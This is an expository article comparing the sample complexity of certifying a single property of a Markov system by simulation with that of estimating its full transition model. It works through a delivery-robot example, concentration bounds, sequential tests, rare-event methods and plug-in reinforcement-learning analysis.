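# Certifying One Property Versus Learning the Whole Transition Model: How Much Data Each Needs

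## Markov models, policies and what there is to estimate

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states in discrete steps, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, a controller also picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Engineers use both models for systems with faults, noise or lost messages. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking* mentions applications including airbag controllers, cardiac pacemakers and robots. If the probabilities are known, a program can compute the chance of a failure or the expected energy use without running the system.

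The transition probabilities are often unknown, and an analyst can then estimate the chance of a failure in two ways. The first is to run the system many times and count the failures, which is the basic form of statistical model checking. The second is to estimate all the transition probabilities from observed steps and compute the chance of a failure from those estimates, which *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes as model-based statistical model checking. The two methods can need very different amounts of data, and comparing them requires stating exactly what is unknown, what counts as a sample and what the answer has to cover.

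### A robot at a doorway

A delivery robot can be modelled with four states. It drives along a corridor, passes a doorway at one of two speeds, and ends either at its dock or in a collision.

| State and action | to corridor | to doorway | to collision | to dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, drive | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| doorway, fast | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| doorway, slow | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
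| collision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the transition model. It has one row for each pair of state and action and one column for each next state, and each cell gives P(next state | state, action). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state (model-checking papers also call it a "strategy" or "scheduler"). Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. For example, the chain for the policy "always fast" leaves out the slow row. If the policy picks actions at random, each row of the chain is the average of that state's action rows, weighted by the probability that the policy picks each action.

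A reachability probability is the chance that a run ever enters a given set of states. Write x for the chance of a collision from the corridor and y for the chance from the doorway. Under "always fast",

x = 0.20x + 0.80y and y = 0.05 + 0.05x.

The first equation gives x = y, and the second then gives y = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, or about 0.053. At slow speed the same calculation gives 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. Step-bounded reachability limits the number of steps. At full speed, the chance of a collision is 0.048 within three steps and 0.0512 within four.

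The 0.20 chance of lingering in the corridor has no effect on the unbounded collision probability, which is 1/19. Knowing that probability isn't enough to determine the doorway row, because a doorway that sends the robot back with probability 0.24, into a collision with probability 0.04 and on to the dock with probability 0.72 gives the same value.

### Value, discount and horizon

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good policies from data, works with rewards. Each step pays a reward, here always a number between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy from a state is the expected total from there on. There are two common ways to keep the total finite. One is to stop every run after H steps, so that values lie between 0 and H. The other is to multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1:

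V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the run starts in s ].

Because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), discounted values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale on which future rewards matter. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and a reward's weight halves with about every seven steps of delay.

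A reachability probability is a value too, for a suitable reward. Pay 1 when the robot enters the collision state and nothing anywhere else. The reward must come only once, so let the collision state lead to a fresh sink state that pays nothing. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, use this redirection to write reachability probabilities as expected rewards. Every run now earns either 1 or 0, and the expected total is

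1 × P(collision) + 0 × P(no collision) = P(collision).

So the value can never exceed 1, however long the run is. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) gives the same identity without a discount, and defines the reward of a run as 1 if it reaches the target.

Adding a discount changes the quantity being estimated. For the fast robot starting in the corridor, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 lowers the value from 0.053 to about 0.041, because later collisions count for less. The lower value is also the probability of a collision if each step carries a 10% risk of ending the run. Results for discounted values therefore apply to reachability only with some care about the horizon.

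### How many unknown numbers there are

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions available in each. Each row of the transition model has S entries that sum to 1, so S−1 of them determine the last. A Markov chain has S rows and hence S(S−1) free entries. An MDP has SA rows and hence SA(S−1) free entries, or roughly S²A, which *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) gives as the model size.

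All comparisons of data requirements use the same example, which has S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, discount factor γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, so its values lie between 0 and 10. Its transition model has 1,000 × 10 × 999 = 9,990,000 free entries. Fixing a policy reduces the model to a Markov chain with 999,000 free entries. A certificate of one property, such as "from the start state this controller has a value of at least 7", contains a single number.

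The number of unknowns doesn't by itself determine how much data an analyst needs. Many different transition tables give the same value, as the two doorways did, and errors in different entries can partly cancel. Still, ten million numbers are so many more than one that it makes sense to ask whether an analyst who wants only the one should ever collect enough data to estimate all ten million.

### Error, confidence and sample complexity

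No finite amount of data gives the exact value of an unknown probability. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but the tosses may have been a fluke. A guarantee therefore needs two tolerances: the allowed error ε between the estimate and the true value, and the maximum probability δ that the estimate misses by more than ε. Statisticians call such an answer "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The probability in δ comes from the random sampling, since the true value is fixed.

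The running example uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 10, an error of 0.1 is 1% of the range. For a collision probability, the same ε would be an error of ten percentage points, which is useless for a robot that collides in one run out of 19, so ε is meaningful only relative to the range of the quantity being estimated.

The usual confidence intervals hold with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of samples is chosen in advance. If an analyst keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough, the stopping point depends on the data and that guarantee no longer follows. Kueffner and colleagues find this flaw in the correctness proofs of most published algorithms that check MDPs by repeated sampling, though they could not reliably make the programs fail, probably because the intervals in use are so wide. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a set of intervals that hold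 at all sample sizes at once.

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to get within ε with probability at least 1−δ. Papers differ in what they count as a sample. A transition sample is one observed step, while a run, or trajectory, is a whole simulated sequence, so one run of H steps contains H transition samples. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts trajectories, whereas Chen and colleagues count single transitions when they study simulators. Comparing their sample counts without converting units would introduce an error of a factor of H.

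Most of the theory is minimax, meaning that a method is judged by how many samples it needs on the hardest system in a class. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for some method on every system in the class. A lower bound is a number that every method needs on at least one system in the class. When the two agree up to constant and logarithmic factors, theorists regard the problem as settled. But Kueffner and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed depends heavily on the true probabilities, so a worst-case bound may not mean much in practice.

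### Where the data come from

The most convenient source of data is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The analyst can use it to place the robot in the doorway a thousand times without waiting for it to get there. Chen and colleagues treat this as an idealised setting, useful because it separates the data needed for estimation from the data needed for exploration.

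In physical systems and many simulators, every run must begin in the start state, and the analyst chooses actions along the way. Learning about states that runs seldom reach therefore takes many steps, most of which go into getting there. This may hardly matter for a single question about runs from the start state, because rarely reached states tend to have little effect on the answer.

The weakest source is a fixed log of past behaviour. If the robot always went through the doorway fast, the analyst cannot learn from the log, however long it is, how often the robot collides when moving slowly. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how often the log includes the states and actions that the new policy will visit.

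### What is known beforehand

Settings also differ in what the analyst knows before sampling. In the white-box setting, the analyst knows the entire transition model and needs no data. In the grey-box setting, the analyst knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This can greatly reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Under "always fast", the robot's table has 4 × 3 = 12 free entries in general, but knowing which entries are zero leaves only three, one in the corridor row and two in the doorway row. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes that the analyst knows only the number of possible successors for each state and action.

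In the black-box setting the analyst does not know which transitions exist, but does know a lower bound p_min on every non-zero probability. That is enough to recover the missing zeros eventually. Suppose the data support lower bounds on the probabilities of all successors seen so far, and these bounds add up to more than 1 − p_min. Then there is no room left for another successor. (The words are not standard. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, use "white-box" for a system that one can run at will and "black-box" for a fixed set of recorded runs, which is a distinction about access.)

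Kueffner and colleagues explain that without either kind of knowledge, no finite sample can in general support a guarantee about unbounded reachability. For example, the docked robot might roll back into the corridor with probability one in a billion per step, which no realistic test would detect. The robot would then always return to the corridor eventually, and each new trip would carry another 1/19 chance of a collision, so the probability that it eventually collides would be 1 instead of 1/19. Limiting the length of the run removes the difficulty, because within 1,000 steps the hidden transition can change the collision probability by at most 1,000 in a billion. Discounting has much the same effect.

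Nearly all of this work also assumes that the analyst can see which state the system is in and knows which actions are available in each state. Much of the reinforcement-learning theory takes the reward function as given too, so only the transition model has to be learned.

### What the answer has to cover

The smallest target is the value of one policy from one start state, such as the probability that a controller crashes within 50 steps of leaving the depot. Runs from the depot estimate that probability directly, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, S.

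A planner may need more than this, either the values of one reward at all 1,000 states, each within ε, or a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The running example has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to try one by one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) studies the obvious method of filling the table with observed frequencies and planning as if they were the true probabilities. A value computed from such a table is called a plug-in estimate. The number of samples needed for planning grows like SA, more slowly than the number of entries in the table.

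The largest target is a guarantee for every reward, or every policy, at once. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) motivates it with the case where people design a reward by hand and then revise it, so the same data should work for the revised reward too. The paper requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, a single data set yields a near-optimal policy for every reward function. This is much stronger than a separate 95% guarantee for each reward, under which every data set could still fail for some reward. The amount of data needed in the worst case grows like S²A, and work on the exact bounds continues, for instance in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026).

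Such a uniform guarantee comes close to knowing the model, because the entries of the transition model are also properties. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ within one step from s after action a. In a system with 1,000 states, a typical entry may be around 0.001, so an estimate accurate to within 0.1 gives almost no information about it. But the probability that the next state lies in a given set of states is also a property, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets. The largest error over all of them is the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of the next state, which can be large even when the error in each entry is very small.

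The questions for the running example are how many transition samples each of these targets needs at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and how accurate the 9,990,000 entries must be for the answers computed from them to be accurate.

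## Estimating one probability by running the system

To estimate the probability that a property holds for one policy and one start state, an analyst can ignore the transition model, run the system repeatedly, score each run 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't, and average the scores. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, argued for simulation because numerical methods scale poorly as the model grows and work only for restricted classes of systems. A verdict based on simulation may be wrong, but the analyst can bound the probability of error.

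*Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) presents APMC, a tool that saves memory by never storing more than one run at a time. The paper tests it on the dining philosophers problem, in which n philosophers share n forks and each needs two forks to eat. The property checked was that if someone is hungry, someone eventually eats. The numerical model checker PRISM needed about 2,470 seconds for 25 philosophers, a chain with roughly 10²⁴ states, and ran out of memory at 30. On the same computer, APMC took 823 seconds for 30 philosophers and 8,364 seconds for 100. But PRISM was faster up to 20 philosophers and its answers had no sampling error, so these results support simulation mainly for large systems.

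Simulation also requires few assumptions about the system. Legay and Delahaye note that it works on infinite-state systems and usually doesn't need the Markov property. Ngo and Legay (2016), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking*, apply it directly to hardware models written in SystemC, a C++ library, without building a separate formal model. But simulation needs a rule for making every choice the system leaves open. SystemC doesn't fix the order in which waiting processes run, so Ngo and Legay use a scheduler that picks one at random. The resulting estimate holds for that random scheduler and may be wrong for the worst possible order. In an MDP, the fixed policy determines the choices, and comparing policies is a separate problem.

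### Why the number of states drops out

Let p be the true probability, X₁, …, Xₙ the outcomes of n runs, and p̂ their average. All runs start in the same state, follow the same policy and use fresh randomness, so the outcomes are independent and each equals 1 with probability p. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of λ times the summed deviations gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · (E[e^(λ(X−p))])ⁿ ≤ e^(−λnε + nλ²/8).

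The second inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random variable confined to an interval of length 1. The choice λ = 4ε makes the exponent as small as possible, namely −2nε². Underestimates obey the same bound, so the estimate misses by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Model-checking papers call this the Okamoto bound or the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs.

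Neither S nor A appears in it, because the number of ones follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on n and p. If the four-state robot and a chain with a billion states have the same p, their records of ones and zeros have the same distribution, so every statistical method performs equally well on both.

The size of the system can still affect how long each run takes. In the philosophers experiment, the runs grew from 20 steps with 3 philosophers to 148 steps with 100. For properties without a time limit, it may be unclear when a run can stop.

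Confidence is cheap in this formula and precision is expensive. Hérault and colleagues used δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which takes only 6.4 times as many runs as δ = 0.05. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many. (Their own formula, 4 ln(2/δ)/ε², is eight times larger than necessary, so APMC could have been considerably faster.)

The coin-toss argument also works only if a single run is enough to tell whether that run satisfies the property. This fails for nested properties, such as the requirement that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which it collides with probability at most 0.01. Checking one run then means estimating the collision probability from the states along it, and each estimate takes more runs. Legay and Delahaye report that the number of samples for such properties grows exponentially with the number of tests. The known methods for nested properties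 also require the Markov property, even if every part of the requirement has a time limit.

### The cost for the running example

The running example involves a discounted value between 0 and 10 instead of a probability. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case too. If every outcome lies between a and b, the required number of runs is

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A discounted sum has infinitely many terms, so the analyst has to cut each run off somewhere. The rewards after step T contribute at most γᵀ/(1−γ) = 10 × 0.9ᵀ, which falls below 0.01 at T = 66. That leaves 0.09 of the allowed error of 0.1 for the sampling. With δ = 0.05,

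n ≥ 100 × 3.689 / (2 × 0.09²), or 22,771 runs.

At 66 steps each, the runs produce about 1.5 million transition samples. The transition model has 9,990,000 free entries, so the analyst can certify the controller with about one observed step for every seven unknown probabilities. Doubling the number of states would roughly quadruple the number of entries but wouldn't change the number of samples needed. The analyst only has to be able to reset the system to its start state, and doesn't need a generative model.

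### Testing a threshold

A certificate often requires only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the robot may collide within four steps in fewer than 10% of runs. The true probability at full speed is 0.0512, so the robot meets this limit, and an estimate of 0.05 or 0.06 would give the same answer.

If the true probability were extremely close to 0.10, no practical number of runs would settle the question. The analyst therefore chooses an indifference region, say from 0.09 to 0.11, in which either verdict is acceptable. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares how well the two ends of the region explain the data. After m runs with d collisions, it computes

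L = (0.11ᵈ × 0.89ᵐ⁻ᵈ) / (0.09ᵈ × 0.91ᵐ⁻ᵈ).

The analyst declares the robot unsafe once L reaches (1−β)/α, declares it safe once L falls to β/(1−α), and otherwise runs it again. The target probability of declaring a safe robot unsafe is α, and the target probability of declaring an unsafe robot safe is β. With both at 0.05, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

Each collision multiplies L by about 1.22, and each run without one multiplies it by about 0.978. At the robot's true collision rate, L falls to 1/19 after roughly 270 runs on average. If the true rate were exactly 0.10, the average would be about 1,900. Both figures are far below the 18,445 runs that guarantee an estimate within 0.01, because the test only determines which side of the region the probability lies on.

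Wald's limits are slightly approximate, so one of the two error probabilities may exceed its target, although their sum stays within α + β. Legay and Delahaye give an example with targets of 0.2 and 0.1, where the error probabilities are guaranteed only to stay within 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated tests, the error rates were 0.175 and 0.082, both below their targets.

Checking after every run is valid here because Wald's proof accounts for stopping at the first crossing. The single sampling plan, a fixed-size alternative, sets the number of runs n in advance and accepts the property if more than c of them satisfy it. Legay and Delahaye say the sequential test is faster except in some special situations.

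### Sound and unsound intervals

The Okamoto bound is always valid but often wider than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower end is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the value at which a count at least as low would have probability δ/2. If 51 of 1,000 robot runs end in a collision, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.038 to 0.067, while Okamoto's is 0.008 to 0.094.

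Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend Clopper–Pearson for this reason in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, while Okamoto's bound needs 18,445. The analyst can compute the number of runs before starting because the worst case is known to be an observed fraction of one half, a result they take from *What Are the Odds?*. Little improvement is possible in that worst case, since even the textbook normal approximation gives 9,604.

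The normal approximation also gives the interval found in most textbooks, usually called the Wald interval. It is unsound, meaning that for some values of p it contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. When that happens, the estimated spread is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, so a 95% interval misses the true value more than 60% of the time. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals do better on average over all p, but none guarantees the stated confidence for every p.

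An interval built for a fixed number of runs, even Clopper–Pearson, is unsound if the analyst recomputes it after each run and stops once it is narrow enough. With the Wald interval, this procedure is the Chow–Robbins method, and its coverage is correct only in the limit as ε goes to zero. One sound alternative splits δ between two samples. The first gives a rough estimate of p, and the second uses the number of runs required for the worst p compatible with that estimate.

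Expected rewards are harder because the shape of their distribution is unknown. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, for a fixed number of runs. For every threshold x, compare the observed fraction of runs with total reward at most x to the true probability of such a run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest difference over all thresholds is at most

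Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

A lower limit for the mean reward is the average over all runs after replacing each reward in the highest-reward fraction Δ with the minimum possible reward. An upper limit is the average after replacing each reward in the lowest-reward fraction Δ with the maximum possible reward.

With the 22,771 runs of the running example, Δ is 0.009. Suppose every run had a discounted total of exactly 7. Moving 0.9% of the runs down to 0 lowers the mean by 0.063, and moving 0.9% up to 10 raises it by 0.027. The DKW interval is therefore 0.09 wide, half the width of Hoeffding's. Half is the best case, and the DKW interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. But the gain depends on the data, so an analyst who must set the error in advance still needs Hoeffding's formula.

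Budde and colleagues also looked up the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. Eight can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Of these, five use a sound method, but three of those five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten tools let the user set the error instead, and only two of them use a sound method, which is also Okamoto's. The group's own tool, MODES, had similar problems until they replaced its methods.

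They then measured whether unsound methods cause errors on realistic models. They took 44 benchmark instances with expected rewards and analysed each 5,000 times at 95% confidence, with 1,000 runs per analysis for the fixed-size methods. Coverage is the fraction of these analyses whose interval contained the reference value. They computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for each measured coverage and called a shortfall significant only if that whole interval lay below 95%.

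| Method | Instances significantly below 95% | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 10 of 44 | 90.8% |
| Student's t interval | 9 of 44 | 90.2% |
| Chow–Robbins | 16 of 44 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding, fixed number of runs | 0 of 44 | 100% |
| DKW | 0 of 44 | 99.9% |

The normal interval's average coverage was 94.6%, and on most of these models it was close to the stated 95%. Chow–Robbins was much worse. On one instance, more than a quarter of its intervals missed the true probability, although the stated confidence allows only one in twenty. The researchers also tried a sound method, in which they fixed the allowed error and used Hoeffding's inequality, but the analysis exceeded its ten-minute limit 39 times.

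DKW bounds the whole distribution of rewards, so the same runs also yield limits for quantities other than the mean. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) applied it to a chain with 17 billion states in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*. They estimated the 0.3-quantile, which is the smallest reward r such that at least 30% of runs earn r or less. With 100 runs, they bounded it between 9 and 11, and with 1,000 runs, between 10 and 11. They also estimated the mean from 1,000 runs as 12.90, with a lower limit of 11.82, but could not give a finite upper limit because the total reward of a run had no known maximum.

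### Failures too rare to observe

Simulation works poorly when failures are very rare. Highly reliable systems can have failure probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻²⁰ or lower, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), so an error of 0.01 is too large to be useful. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the Okamoto formula gives about 1.8 × 10¹² runs.

Most of that number comes from guaranteeing the same error for every p, including p = ½. An analyst who only wants to rule out a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ needs far fewer runs. If the failure probability were q or more, n runs would all succeed with probability at most (1−q)ⁿ. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives n ≈ ln 20 / q, or roughly 3/q. About 3 million runs without a failure rule out a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence.

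Three million runs of one minute each would still take one robot 5.7 years. The robot also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a true failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the limit, it would complete 3 million runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs, and the analyst must choose that plan before seeing any failures.

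Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for the change afterwards. Suppose a failure requires three faults in a row, each with probability 0.01, giving it a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the simulation raises each fault probability to 0.5, one run in eight fails on average, and each failing run counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1. The expected average is still 10⁻⁶. Because every outcome lies between 0 and 8 × 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence after 11,805 runs. Plain simulation would need nearly 400 million runs for similar precision.

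But computing those weights requires the original probabilities. This is often no obstacle for Markov chains because, as Kueffner and colleagues point out, people usually simulate chains that they know but that would take too much computation to analyse exactly. An analyst who can only watch an unknown system run cannot use the method.

Choosing the new probabilities is difficult too. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) describes a way to refine them repeatedly, but the initial choice must already produce a few runs with the rare property. It is also hard to bound the error formally unless the modified model is known to be perfect. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) contrasts this limitation with splitting, for which useful confidence intervals are available.

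In importance splitting, when a run reaches an intermediate stage on the way to failure, the simulator continues it as several independent copies, each with a smaller weight. The system's probabilities stay unchanged. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives a coin-tossing example in which the rare event is three heads and each copy that succeeds counts as 1/7.

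Splitting doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the simulator must be able to save a state and restart from it, which a physical robot in mid-corridor cannot do. Splitting also needs an importance function, a score that is higher for states from which failure is more likely. A poor score wastes the copies. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that some earlier automatic methods are ineffective when the rarity comes from the timing of events, and derives a score that takes the timers into account. The scores at which to split must also be chosen, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) finds that efficiency depends strongly on this choice.

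When failures are rare, estimating transition probabilities can also take less data than counting failures. In the three-fault example, if a generative model lets the analyst test each stage separately and 1,000 samples of each contain 10 faults, Clopper–Pearson upper limits that hold jointly at 95% are about 0.019 per stage. Their product is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so 3,000 transition samples are enough to certify that limit. Certifying it by counting failures would take about 430,000 failure-free runs. The advantage depends on being able to start at any stage. If every run must begin at the first stage, only one in 10,000 reaches the third, and collecting 1,000 samples there takes about 10 million runs.

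## Planning with an empirical model whose entries are still inaccurate

Averaging the results of runs evaluates one policy at a time, and the running example has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. An analyst who wants a good policy usually estimates the transition model instead. The plug-in method draws N next states for every state-action pair and plans with the observed frequencies.

In the late 1990s, Kearns and Singh showed in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* that planning can find a near-optimal policy from an inaccurate table. Their result counters an old objection that an accurate table must take far more data than a good policy does. Supporters of "direct" methods such as Q-learning, which estimates values from experience without building a table, often argued this way. With ε, δ and γ held fixed, the number of samples per pair in Kearns and Singh's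 bound grows only like log S, so a row of the table has at most on the order of log S non-zero entries, although the true row may have S. They call such a table "a terrible approximation" to the true probabilities.

### From errors in the table to errors in values

The reason is easiest to see for one fixed policy. Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain with an S × S table P. Let P̂ be the table of observed frequencies, r the column of rewards and V the column of true values. The product PV is then the column of expected values at the next state. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, both in the true chain and in the estimated one:

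V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and splitting the difference, gives

V̂ − V = γP̂(V̂ − V) + γ(P̂ − P)V.

Solving for V̂ − V gives the identity on which Chen and colleagues build their analysis:

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V.

The inverse equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, so it adds up one-step errors along a run of the estimated chain, discounting later ones. Each row sums to 1/(1−γ), so the inverse can magnify the largest one-step error at most tenfold in the running example.

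The one-step errors are the S entries of (P̂ − P)V. Each state's error is the average of V over its N sampled next states minus the true expected value of V at the next state. Errors in individual table entries matter only through that average, and they can cancel. This is why the robot's two doorways gave the same collision probability. Their rows differ by 0.19 for the corridor, −0.01 for the collision and −0.18 for the dock. Multiplying these differences by the collision probabilities from those three states, 1/19, 1 and 0, gives 0.01, −0.01 and 0, which sum to zero.

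The identity also explains how a factor of S disappears. Suppose the true row is spread evenly over 1,000 states and the analyst draws 100 samples from it. At least 900 of the estimated entries are then zero, and the total variation distance between the two rows is at least 0.9. But the estimated average of V is the average of 100 independent numbers between 0 and 10, so its standard error is at most 0.5, and this would still be true with a million states. The analyst needs all S averages to be accurate at once, but this makes the number of samples needed per row grow only logarithmically with S. Making the whole row accurate in total variation would take a number of samples proportional to S.

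This argument works only if V does not depend on the data. If someone saw the 100 samples first and then assigned a value of 10 to every state that had not appeared and 0 to the rest, the estimated average would be 0 and the true average at least 9. The analyst does not know the true V, but the samples cannot change it. If the analyst fixes L reward functions before sampling, Kearns and Singh's bound grows only by a factor of order log L. A guarantee for every possible reward needs many more samples, because it must also hold when V depends on the data.

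### Reducing the dependence on the horizon

The remaining work is to find out how N depends on the horizon. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of an average using the variance of the numbers that go into it. Let σ(s) be the standard deviation of V at the next state after s. With probability at least 1−δ, the one-step error at every state s is at most

C × ( σ(s)√(L/N) + L/((1−γ)N) ),

where L is now log(S/δ) and C is a constant. For large N the term with σ dominates. Since all values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), σ is at most 1/(1−γ), and the inverse contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The error in V̂ is therefore of order 1/((1−γ)²√N) at most, and getting it below ε takes about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per state. In the running example that is a million, without constants and logarithms.

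This bound is loose because it treats every step of a run as if it were as uncertain as possible. A step has the greatest possible uncertainty when it leads with equal probability to a state of value 0 or a state of value 10. After such a step, the later rewards are certain to be all 0 or all 1, depending on which state was reached, so the later steps add no uncertainty about the total reward.

The law of total variance makes this exact. If the run visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then

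Var(total reward) = E[ γ²σ²(s₀) + γ⁴σ²(s₁) + γ⁶σ²(s₂) + … ].

The total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the discounted variances along a run can add up to at most 1/(1−γ)².

The error bound adds standard deviations, so the bound on total variance must be converted. A run has about H = 1/(1−γ) steps that matter, where H is the effective horizon. If their variances sum to at most H², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of their standard deviations to √(H × H²) = H^1.5, compared with H² in the cruder argument. Dividing by √N, setting the result equal to ε and solving for N gives about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state, or 100,000 in the running example. Chen and colleagues make the same conversion with discounted sums and Jensen's inequality.

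The law of total variance applies to runs of the true chain, because V and σ belong to that chain, but the identity uses the estimated chain's inverse. The inverses for the two chains nearly agree when N is very large. To cover smaller samples, Chen and colleagues observe that the difference between the inverses, multiplied by σ, is the plug-in error in the value of a chain whose reward in state s is σ(s). The identity therefore applies to this error too, leaving a smaller remainder to which it can be applied again. Each round shrinks the remainder by a factor of order √(1/((1−γ)N)), ignoring logarithms, so the process converges as soon as N exceeds a multiple of 1/(1−γ). Four rounds are enough for γ = 0.9.

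For one fixed policy, the plug-in method thus estimates the values at all S states to within ε from about S/((1−γ)³ε²) transition samples in total, or 10⁸ in the running example. Direct simulation has the same worst-case rate, because it needs about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) runs from each state, with about 1/(1−γ) steps per run. An empirical model becomes useful when the analyst has to find the policy as well as evaluate it.

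### When the data also choose the policy

Let π* be the best policy in the true MDP and π̂ the best policy in the estimated one. The analyst wants V(π*) − V(π̂), the loss from using π̂, to be small. This loss is the sum of three differences:

[V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle difference cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the estimated MDP. The result for a fixed policy applies to V(π*) − V̂(π*), because π* doesn't depend on the samples. The remaining term is the error in evaluating π̂, where the same data are used both to select the policy and to estimate its value.

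A planner that picks the action with the highest observed success rate tends to overestimate how often that action succeeds. Suppose ten actions each succeed with probability 0.5 and the analyst tries each one 100 times. The highest of the ten observed rates will be about 0.58 on average, so the planner overestimates the chosen action's success probability by about 0.08 on average.

In the proof, the difficulty appears in the product (P̂ − P)V̂*, where V̂* is the column of best values in the estimated MDP. The planner computed V̂* from every row of P̂, including the one that now multiplies it, so Bernstein's inequality does not apply. A guarantee that covers all policies at once would bring back the factor of S that the identity had removed, because the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to S. For 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, that logarithm is about 2,300.

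In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang give a method that needs fewer samples. They pick a state s and change the estimated MDP so that every action in s leads back to s with certainty and gives reward (1−γ)u. This makes s absorbing, with value exactly u. All the other rows stay the same. The optimal values in this altered MDP do not depend on any sample drawn at s, so they are independent of the estimated rows for s, and Bernstein's inequality applies to those rows again.

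If u equals V̂*(s), the altered MDP and the original estimate have the same best values at every state, because the rest of the system depends on s only through its value. This u depends on the samples drawn at s, but it is a single number between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the proof can use a grid of possible values. Chen and colleagues use N + 1 evenly spaced points, which are 0.0001 apart in the running example, where N = 100,000. Making Bernstein's inequality hold for all 100,001 altered MDPs at once adds about 11.5 to a logarithm, whereas covering all policies would add 2,300. Changing u changes the best values by at most the same amount, so one of the grid points reproduces V̂* to within 0.0001.

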